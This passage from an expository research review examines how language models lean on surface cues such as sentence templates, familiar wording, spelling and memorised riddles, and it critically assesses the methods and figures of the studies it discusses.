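If models have the knowledge but don't apply it, a suitable instruction might be enough to correct them. Jo tried several on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 tries for each. When told it was an expert adviser, the model still recommended walking every time. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the success rate to 30%. A method from job interviews, which required the model to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, raised the rate from 0% to 85%. Combining this method with the facts about the user gave 95%, and adding further background gave 100%.

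The model's success depended on how it described the task. In all 17 successful answers, it wrote that the car had to get to the car wash, while in the three failures it wrote that the person had to get there. As with two-hop questions, the model could use the missing step once it had written that step down. But the experiment tested only one model on one question, so it does not show that the method works for other hidden requirements.

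The improvement disappeared when the same instruction was part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, again without extended reasoning. With a prompt of about ten lines, the model was right in all 100 tries. Jo then placed the four steps inside a working interview-coaching app's prompt, which has more than 60 lines. The model was right in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

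Jo suggests that the longer prompt made the model answer before reasoning, because the prompt included instructions such as "Lead with specifics". In one informal trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through the four steps, concluded that the car had to be at the car wash, and recommended driving instead.

The main experiment gives little support for this explanation. In the 20 failed tries with the first profile, the model never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, either before or after answering. With the second profile, only two of the six correct answers mentioned it, so the other four may have been right for the wrong reason. The longer prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, so the prompt's length may matter less than its instructions. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions,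 so it is unclear how much of its perfect score came from the four steps.

Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal down into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly improved selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.041. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its pR by 0.049 but left its pA almost unchanged, so the model became more cautious but not more accurate.

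A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then behaved as if the requirement almost always applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test with only questions where the requirement applies would not have shown this drop, because the model's pA hardly changed.

The format of CORE-100 may have made the prompts look less useful than they are. Models had to put their choice on the first line, so unless they had already reasoned privately, they could list the necessary conditions only after choosing. Jo suspects that this order caused the failures in the longer prompt.

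GPT-5.4's results on HOB, where models could write their answers freely, fit this explanation. Listing conditions raised the share of questions the model answered correctly on all ten tries from 71.8% to 82.4% when a requirement applied, and from 58.9% to 70.9% when it didn't. Both figures are necessary because an overall score can rise while one of them falls. With the same prompt, Llama 4 Scout gained 6.6 points overall on HOB but fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions with a hidden requirement.

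## When sentence pattern stands in for meaning

The grammar of a question can cue an answer, just as a short distance cues "walk" in the car wash question. In the Paris example from Shaib and colleagues, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same order of adverb, verb, name and past participle.

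A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech. Sentences with the same template can have unrelated meanings, as with "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

### How a template becomes a shortcut

A template gives a clue to a question's subject if it is much more common in questions on that subject than in others. Suppose 5% of the training questions are about countries, and a certain template occurs in 30% of those but only 2% of all questions. Then 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.02, or 75%, of the questions with this template are about countries. If "Paris" appears in this template, a model can answer "France" and will usually be right, whatever the other words are. It will be wrong when the same template is used to ask about something else, such as the food people eat in Paris.

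Models' internal signals carry information about sentence templates. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) examined about 2,000 pairs of sentences that shared a template but not a meaning, and measured how similar the signals for the two sentences were in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. On a scale where randomly paired sentences score 0 and the maximum is 1, similarity stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases, which share a meaning but usually not a template, had similar signals mainly in the middle layers. Template information is therefore available throughout the network, but this does not show that the model uses it to choose an answer.

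### Five versions of each prompt

To find out what a model relies on, Shaib and colleagues wrote each prompt in five versions.

| Version | Example | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Wording used in training | Whether the model can give the answer |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Template and meaning | Whether it needs the exact words |
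| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Template | Whether it responds to a change of meaning |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Template | Whether the template is enough when the words make no sense |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Meaning | Whether it can manage without the template |

Each version was then tested with two templates, one from its own subject area and one from another. A model that relies on meaning should do well on the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions with either template, and should not answer "France" to the antonym and disfluent versions. A model that relies on the template should answer "France" even to those two, but be less accurate when the template comes from another area.

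### One template for each type of fact

In a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact had its own template, and the one for countries produced statements such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". After training, the models had to supply the last item, such as "France". The table shows the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. "Own" means the template the model learned for that type of fact.

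| Version | 1B, own | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The 13B model's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 with another area's template. Larger models were no less affected, with drops of 0.51 at 1B, 0.41 at 7B and 0.54 at 13B. Models without instruction tuning showed the same pattern, falling from 0.94 to 0.37 at 13B.

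Answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" was not typical of the six models tested (three sizes, each with and without instruction tuning), which limits what the Paris example shows. If the template were enough to trigger the answer, accuracy on disfluent prompts should have been high whenever the template was the right one. But it never exceeded 0.28, and no model did better with the right template than with a wrong one.

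The antonym result, 0.93 at 13B, is weaker evidence than it looks that the template can override meaning. The antonym version of the country statement is "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". To lack a detachment is to be connected, so a careful reader might also answer "France". This version also keeps the small words "is", "to", "a" and "with", most of which disappear in the disfluent version ("operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under"). The models may have relied on those words as much as on the sequence of parts of speech.

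The paraphrases change the template, yet the 13B model still got 84% of them right, which also suggests that the template was not the only cue. The 1B model got only 53% right, so it depended more on sentence form.

It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a mistake. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the statements vague, because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed the subject area. Apart from the name, the form of the sentence was therefore the only clue to which fact the model should give. In one test, a model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province". The expected answer was "Spain", but the template came from statements about what kind of thing something is. It had come to stand for that question, and "province" is a reasonable answer to it.

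The experiment does show that models readily learn to treat the form of a sentence as a sign of its subject. It is weaker evidence on whether form overrides meaning, because the wording carried so little meaning. In "Where is Paris located?", by contrast, "where" and "located" make the subject clear.

### Whether the models had memorised the pairs

The Paris example also has a simpler explanation. "Paris" and "France" appear together so often that a model might answer "France" whenever "Paris" is the only word it can make sense of.

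Shaib and colleagues reply that a model that had only memorised pairs would give the right answer with any template. In their controlled experiment, the pairs stayed the same and accuracy still fell by more than half at 13B, so memorised pairs cannot fully explain that drop. The pairs were also not enough to produce the answer reliably in the disfluent prompts.

The reply is weaker for "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" In the experiment, the matching template did not raise accuracy on nonsense prompts, so when a model answers one "correctly", the familiar pair is at least as likely to be the reason as the grammar. Both explanations could also be true, since a model may store several facts about Paris and use the form of the question to select one.

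### Tests of ready-made models

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of training examples made by inserting material into fixed instruction templates. In one task, Sentiment140, the model decides whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. In another, E-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each cell below gives accuracy with templates classed as belonging to the task, then accuracy with the others.

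| Model | Sentiment140, synonym | Sentiment140, disfluent | E-SNLI, synonym | E-SNLI, disfluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.63 → 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.74 |

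The effect varies by model. On synonym prompts, OLMo-2-7B and both GPT models lose accuracy on both tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick loses almost none on E-SNLI (0.84 to 0.81) and none on Sentiment140. Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama-4-Maverick's E-SNLI results as a sign of memorisation, but the model may instead have inferred the task from the two sentences, however the instruction was phrased.

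Reliance on the template or on meaning doesn't explain some of the other figures. GPT-4o answered 89% of E-SNLI prompts correctly when random words made the instruction meaningless, but only 44% when synonyms preserved its meaning. Both versions keep the template, so a model relying on either the template or the meaning should have done at least as well with the synonyms.

The antonym prompts gave some clearer examples of models missing a change of meaning. In one tweet, someone was looking forward to making art and playing a computer game. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", GPT-4o-mini answered that the attitude was positive. It may have ignored the word "not", or treated it as a mistake in an odd question.

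The main weakness of these tests is how the researchers sorted the templates. They did not know which templates each model had seen with which material, so they sorted by the model's answers. If the model answered correctly with a template's exact wording, they treated that combination of template and material as belonging to the subject area, and if it answered wrongly, as coming from another area. They then compared the two groups on the reworded versions.

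This method can produce a gap even if the model has learned no link between syntax and subject area. Rewording a prompt with synonyms changes it very little, so a model that failed the original, perhaps because its wording was unclear, will probably fail the new version too. The researchers also excluded examples that a model got right with every template, which removed cases where phrasing made no difference. The results show that these models are sensitive to how an instruction is phrased, but not that a link between template and subject area causes this sensitivity.

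The samples also appear to be small. Llama-4-Maverick's Sentiment140 scores are all multiples of one sixth in the first group and of one ninth in the second, so the groups may have had as few as six and nine prompts. With so few prompts, even a fall from 0.83 to 0.56 could be due to chance.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test any reasoning models. They also found that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

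### When structure helps

A model that ignored sentence structure would understand very little. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most content words in a text with invented ones and asked models to translate the result into ordinary English. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".

They also altered a sports article on the day it appeared, so no model could have trained on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly interpreted "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as a player making 88 receptions for 884 yards. It named the wrong teams but correctly identified the subject as American football and a contract. The altered text kept its numbers, word endings and small words such as "for", which gave the model much more information than a bare sequence of parts of speech would. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas offer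 these cases as illustrations, not as a measured success rate.

Their examples suggest that the answer "France" to a nonsensical question could also come from guessing what the question was meant to ask. Guessing the intended meaning is often useful, for instance when a message contains typing errors, but it causes a mistake when the unusual wording is deliberate.

Models can also give structure too little weight. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested sentences with one clause nested inside another, in which only the grammar shows who did what. Some described plausible events and others implausible ones, such as doctors delivering mail. As the nesting became deeper, models relied more on plausibility, and the performance gap between the two kinds of sentence reached 25 points or more. Models seem to use whichever cue has usually worked for that kind of sentence, rather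 than always preferring grammar to meaning. Familiar phrasing may be one such cue in mathematics too, as *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) argues from reworded problems.

### Varied syntax as a remedy

Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax in training data within each subject area. In the earlier example, a template occurred in 30% of questions about countries and 2% of all questions, so it occurred in about 0.5% of questions on other subjects. If developers rephrased questions about countries until the template was equally rare there, it would no longer give any clue to the subject, because only 5% of questions with the template would be about countries, the same share as among all questions.

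Subject areas have to share templates as well as vary them. If developers wrote questions about countries in 20 templates but used none of them for other subjects, each template would still reveal the subject.

The original study did not test this remedy. The team left both varied templates and reasoning models for future work, according to Zewe in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*. The evidence from 2026 comes from related problems. In the closest test, *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that more varied syntax in post-training data made models' refusals of harmful requests much more robust to rephrasing, without reducing their other abilities.

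*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about what causes this failure in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 with published post-training data. About 250 examples in that data taught the model to reject false assumptions in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". The model also learned to reject true assumptions in questions phrased the same way. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

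Murray and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures of examples. Wrongful denials became less common when they removed some of the rejections or added questions of the same form about real inventions. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false assumptions. Like sharing templates between subject areas, adding true cases stops the form of the question from predicting the answer.

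They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for very short answers. The rewritten questions did not, but Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on Tülu 3's data, barely changed. This comparison, which the tests of GPT-4o and Llama-4 lacked, makes it much more likely that Tülu 3 had learned from its own training data to associate the style with short answers, and that the new style did not simply make the questions harder.

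Newer commercial models make similar mistakes. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Murray and colleagues found various kinds of inappropriate responses in every model they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They used an automated search for prompts that cause such errors, so their figures do not measure how often the errors happen in normal use. They also could not trace the cause in these models, because the training data is not public.

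Repetitive phrasing in training does not always make a model more sensitive to wording. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using a single fixed instruction, then measured how much their performance varied when the instruction was paraphrased. Training reduced this variation by roughly 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model, which was less sensitive to begin with, showed no clear change.

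This seems to contradict the OLMo-2 experiment, but the training data differed. Choi's models learned only one task, so the instruction could not help them tell tasks apart. In the OLMo-2 data, each type of fact had its own template, and the template helped the model select the right answer. Fixed phrasing probably does harm mainly when it differs systematically between subjects or tasks.

Developers who generate their own training data could give each subject area the same mix of sentence patterns. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could help, because it lets them set how often chosen features occur across the generated examples. To test this remedy directly, researchers could repeat the OLMo-2 experiment with the same templates used across types of fact, worded so that it is clear which fact each question is about. If the link between template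 and subject caused the drop, accuracy should then be about the same with every template.

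## Unfamiliar wording, spelling and notation

The nonsense question about Paris had a familiar sentence pattern but no meaning. A familiar task can also appear in an unusual form, such as a simple sum inside a long-winded story or a language puzzle in an invented spelling. If a model has learned the method, and not just the task's usual form, the new form should make little difference.

### Reworded mathematics problems

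*Syntactic Blind Spots* includes a word problem in which a dragon breathes fire 1,000 feet. Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far if she holds a gemstone. How far outside the flames can she stand and still hit the dragon? The answer is 1,200 − 1,000 = 200 feet, but a model answered 1,200. When the problem was rewritten in shorter, simpler sentences, the model answered 200.

The researchers tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four collections of school word problems. When a model failed a question, a program searched the questions that model had answered correctly for the one with the most similar grammatical structure. Llama 3 8B then rewrote the failed question to match that structure, and the researchers gave the new version to the model that had failed. The table shows the results for one collection, GSM8K.

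| Model | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Errors repaired | Share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 7B | 24.0 | 35.7 | 154 | 15% |
| Gemma 7B | 37.8 | 46.0 | 109 | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3 | 59.7 | 151 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 83.3 | 103 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5 | 88.9 | 57 | 28% |

On the other collections, the number of repaired errors ranged from 2 (Qwen2.5 on MultiArith) to 279 (Mistral on ASDiv).

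Scores could only rise in this test, because the researchers reworded only the questions that a model had failed. The model might have got some of the other questions wrong if they had been reworded too. The researchers designed but did not run a fairer test, which would reword all the most complex questions and compare accuracy before and after. They also did not try rewordings that kept the grammar just as complex, so they could not rule out that some errors disappeared because any change of wording can change a borderline answer.

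Some rewrites may have changed the meaning too. In one problem, Will invites nine friends to a party, four can't come, and he wants enough cupcakes for "each person" to have eight. "Each person" could include Will, in which case he needs 48 cupcakes. In the rewrite, he wants to "give each person 8 cupcakes", which more naturally leaves him out, so he needs 40. One annotator checked ten rewrites, including this one, and judged that all of them kept the original meaning.

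To measure complexity, the researchers adapted a theory of how hard sentences are for people to read. They count three things:

- Discourse: the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs.
- Integration: for each word, how many of these content words stand between it and the word it depends on.
- Storage: how many grammatical expectations are still open at a given point, such as a subject waiting for its verb.

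In "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", the discourse count is 5, and "12" adds one point of integration because it separates "horses" from "brushes". The score for a whole question is:

(total integration ÷ total discourse) + (highest storage ÷ length) + total discourse

On GSM8K, the questions that models failed had average scores 2.8 to 5.2 points higher than those they answered correctly. The differences were smaller in the other collections, and there was mostly no difference on MultiArith. The score's last term is the number of content words and its other two terms are usually small, so it mostly measures length, although the researchers describe it as independent of length. The failed questions therefore scored higher mainly because they were longer. Longer word problems often need more arithmetic steps, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of grammar.

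### Language puzzles in an invented spelling

A consistent change of spelling is easier to control than a rewritten story problem, which may differ from the original in several ways at once. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. A model that already knows some of the language may skip the reasoning. Respelling removes this advantage but keeps the puzzle's logic.

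The letters could not simply be shuffled at random. The Turkish ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A respelling may exchange one of these pairs of vowels for another, but it must not split a pair, or the rule would become very hard to find. Here is a small puzzle of this kind with a respelling made up for illustration:

| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
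|---|---|---|
| house / without a house | ev / evsiz | ot / otkum |
| salt / without salt | tuz / tuzsuz | vüm / vümküm |
| tooth / without a tooth | diş / ? | puf / ? |

A model trained on Turkish can fill in "dişsiz" from memory. To reach the respelled answer, "pufkum", it has to infer that the ending depends on the word's last vowel and that u takes the same ending as o.

Khouja and colleagues created as many as six respelled versions of each problem and tested 15 models and model settings, the newest from 2025. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems. On the respelled ones, where only exact answers counted, GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.48. It scored 0.81 on the easiest problems and about 0.31 on the hardest. Extended written reasoning helped considerably, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on respelled problems from 0.30 to 0.44.

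Several results suggest that knowledge of the real languages had raised the original scores. Scores fell most in well-known languages, by about 0.59 on both a Japanese and a Finnish problem. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. For example, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without seeing any Welsh in the puzzle. Scores also fell on five problems from 2025 that had not yet been published, so memorised answers are not the whole explanation. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.25 to 0.20 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.25 to 0.15.

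But respelling itself also seems to make the puzzles harder. Khouja and colleagues gave six easy problems to 172 people who spoke only English. Those who received a respelled version scored nearly 6 points lower, although they could not have relied on knowledge of the original languages. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reasoning models lost about as much as people on the same six problems. So for easy puzzles in little-known languages, the drop is not evidence that these models depended on prior knowledge more than people did.

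Odd spelling could also hurt models because it breaks words into unusual tokens. To test this, the researchers gave Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, problems with a dash between all the letters, or made it read each letter as a separate token. Neither change raised its scores, and they conclude that tokens alone do not explain the drop. However, with normal tokens, the model scored 0.087 on original problems and 0.050 on respelled ones. With dashes, it scored 0.051 and 0.045, so breaking up the original words as well nearly closed the gap. A model may need familiar tokens to reach what it knows about a language, in which case the two explanations overlap. The scores are too low to settle how much tokens matter.

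### Number words with hidden arithmetic

Some olympiad puzzles require both linguistic and arithmetical inference, because number words contain unstated arithmetic. French expresses 29 as 20 + 9, Bengali as 30 − 1 and Birom, a Nigerian language, as 2 × 12 + 5. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) varied how clearly the operations were marked in ten such puzzles, each from a different language. They replaced the real number words with single letters or invented words so that models could not recognise them.

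One of the puzzles comes from Drehu, a language of New Caledonia that counts in twenties. Its number for 31 appeared in four versions:

| Operations | How the puzzle expresses 31 |
|---|---|
| Implicit | masaad pagig nge masaad opbob |
| Familiar symbols | (masaad × pagig) + masaad + opbob |
| Unfamiliar symbols | (masaad β pagig) α masaad α opbob |
| Invented words | (masaad hibcat pagig) xebrut masaad xebrut opbob |

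Here "masaad" is 1, "pagig" is 20 and "opbob" is 10, so the expression means (1 × 20) + 1 + 10. In the implicit version, a solver has to work out both the values of the words and which operations combine them.

Bhattacharya and colleagues ran each puzzle five times on two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Neither could solve the implicit versions consistently. Familiar symbols helped both models greatly, and o1-mini then solved nearly all the puzzles that used single letters. Unfamiliar symbols did not reliably help. When both the numbers and the operations were invented words, o1-mini did worse than with no marking.

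As expected, × and + help, since they turn a language puzzle into ordinary algebra. The results for the unfamiliar symbols α and β are more informative, because these symbols come with the same brackets and show exactly where each operation takes place. A solver only has to work out what they mean, yet the models could not do this consistently. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite Derzhanski and Veneva (2018), who found that human solvers also struggle more when a puzzle marks an operation with an unfamiliar word.

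The models could handle each feature of number systems separately. In one small test, A B = 51, A C = 57 and D B = 41, and the model had to work out that D C = 47. GPT-4 and o1-mini solved this and similar tests of reading direction, subtraction and counting in other bases. As with two-hop questions, the models had trouble combining steps that they could manage one at a time.

On the implicit puzzles, telling o1-mini the name of the language helped more than explaining that numbers may contain hidden addition or multiplication. The model apparently recalled something about how that language counts, which respelling was meant to prevent. The study used only ten puzzles and two models, one of them very small, so it can't show how large any of these effects are in general.

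### Unseen olympiad problems in 2026

The best models have since improved greatly. For *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on the five individual problems of that year's International Linguistics Olympiad before the problems were published. Members of the official jury graded five of the systems under the rules they use for contestants, which give points for explaining the grammar as well as for answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which was above the gold medal cutoff of 70 and would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached silver level with 60.5 points.

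Open models did much worse. Even when the researchers picked the best answer to each task from four medium-sized models, the score was only 20.3 points, too low for an honourable mention. Two small systems that had to run on a single graphics card within 30 minutes scored level with the bottom 5% of contestants.

Sánchez and colleagues also removed the languages' names and background from the problems. Seven models' scores changed by between −11.7 and +7.4 points, and none of the changes was statistically clear. Only the problem on Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, became consistently harder, mainly because removing the language's name also removed the word for "language", which one answer required. This is a weaker test than respelling, because the words stayed the same. However, so little text exists in these five languages that models are very unlikely to have solved the problems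 from memory.

The jury did notice a weakness in how the models used their findings. While contestants tended to build one compact analysis for a whole problem, models often worked from task to task, probably in part because each task had a separate prompt. Gemini proposed a wrong theory of Yélî Dnye colour words in the early tasks, then gave the correct one when a later task explicitly required an explanation of how the words were formed. Models also translated much better from Komnzo, another language of New Guinea, into English than from English into Komnzo.

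### Whether models recognise ungrammatical sentences

Researchers disagree about how to test whether a model knows grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked models directly about sentences and found that their judgments and comprehension were unstable and less accurate than people's. Hu and others (2024) replied that answering questions about grammar is a different skill from knowing it. They compared matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that models usually assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one, in agreement with human judgments.

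*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) makes a similar argument using the example of children, who use language skilfully before they can judge whether a sentence is grammatical. If children can be competent without making explicit judgments, a model's poor judgments do not prove that it lacks competence.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, examined the probability method itself. They measured surprisal, which is higher the less probable a word is in its context:

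S(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a sentence's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals. One study used eight open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", with four kinds of variant.

| Variant | Example | Expected rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|
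| Less common | a glass of cold beer | Smallest |
| Odd in practice | a glass of cold tears | Small |
| Odd in meaning | a glass of cold laptops | Medium |
| Ungrammatical | a glass of water cold | Largest |

The ungrammatical sentences were about as surprising as the "cold tears" type, and the "cold laptops" type was consistently more surprising than either. If surprisal were a good measure of grammaticality, the ungrammatical sentences should have been the most surprising. Leivada and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot infer what a model knows about syntax from probabilities alone.

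This is a good argument against treating a low probability as a sign of bad grammar, but a weaker one against comparing matched sentences. "Cold water" and "water cold" express the same message in the same words, so a preference for the first must have something to do with word order. "Cold laptops", by contrast, expresses a message that hardly anybody would write. According to Leivada and colleagues, Hu and others accepted in 2026 that the likelihood of the message can outweigh grammar, but still hold that probabilities can reveal grammatical knowledge. A model may well prefer the correct order without having anything like a separate category for ungrammatical sentences.

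People are also an imperfect standard. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away" is grammatical, but many readers reject it until they reread it slowly. Human accuracy on such sentences therefore depends on whether the test allows rereading, and a fair comparison with models must account for this.

The olympiad results also weaken the claim that models cannot reason explicitly about grammar. Claude Opus 4.8 earned its points partly by stating the rules of languages it had barely encountered. The eight models in the surprisal experiment were much weaker and were not asked for judgments, so the two results are not directly comparable.

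A related dispute is over how well language models learn "impossible" languages, which are altered versions of real languages with rules that no human language is thought to have. One such rule moves a verb ending four words to the right, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". Kallini and others (2024) found that small GPT-2 models learned such languages less well than English. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that the larger Llama 3.2 3B learns them successfully as long as the full meaning can still be recovered. That model already knew English before its extra training, so it may have learned to turn the altered sentences back into English instead of learning a new language.

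### Text made of invented words

Besides the altered sports article, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a legal passage that began "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Gemini correctly translated this to mean that US federal law overrides conflicting state law, but it later mistranslated a reference to hearing-aid labels as cigarette labels. The passage was already public, but a model that had recalled it would probably have got the hearing aids right.

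Another text was a Reddit post, only a few days old, asking whether a Dutch kind of bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 correctly translated it as a worry about food from a grocery shop, but got many details wrong. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then replaced the invented name of the country with "Netherlands". The new translation was close to the original throughout, except that it was about beef instead of pork. The one real word had evidently enabled the model to use its knowledge of Dutch food.

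These successes are compatible with the failures on respelled puzzles. In the legal passage, the remaining clues point to a familiar subject, and the model can fill in the rest from what it has learned about that subject. Respelled puzzles are designed not to point to a familiar subject, so the solver has to work everything out from the examples.

Sometimes a model merely recognises a famous text. When researchers replaced nearly all the words in the first verse of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" with "BLANK", models still identified the poem from the remaining words and layout. A better test of learning is *The Gostak*, a text adventure game written largely in invented words. Models without web access could not translate its vocabulary at first, but after playing for a while without human help, they worked out roughly correct meanings from how the words were used in the game's responses.

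In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models had to write such text themselves. The instructions described a language identical to English except for one class of words, such as nouns or auxiliary verbs, which the model had to replace with words it invented. The paper argues that models do this by abstracting from meaning rather than by repeating sequences they have seen.

Models seem to make little use of the sound or spelling of an invented word. English speakers may expect a new word that starts with gl- to relate to light, as "glitter" and "glow" do. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that language models show little of this sensitivity to parts of words. This may be because tokenizers split words according to frequency, often into pieces that do not match the parts people notice. A model that interprets "phlaint" as "law" has probably relied almost entirely on the surrounding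 words.

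## Well-known riddles with the trick removed

A model that recognises "Jabberwocky" from a few remaining words can fill in the rest from memory. The same ability can cause errors when a familiar text has been changed, because the memorised answer may no longer fit. Several teams have tested this with riddles and puzzles in which a small edit makes the usual solution unnecessary or wrong. These edits go further than changing only the numbers in a problem, which leaves the usual method intact.

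### Thirty riddles with and without a trick

The riddle about the cowboy and his horse Friday loses its trick when he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived. Fascendini and colleagues tested versions in which he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on either Sunday or Monday.

They gave nine models 30 such pairs, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model graded the 5,400 answers and classed each explanation as inventive if it relied on a trick or an unusual meaning, and as literal otherwise. The 100 human participants each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and how many of the originals each model could recite almost word for word.

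| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
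| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

On average, the models answered 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered riddles correctly. People did better on the altered ones. Judging by the explanations, the models looked for a trick in 49.7% of their answers to altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people. Looking for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to these riddles. People's mistakes on the originals were more varied, with 57.6% coming from taking the riddle literally.

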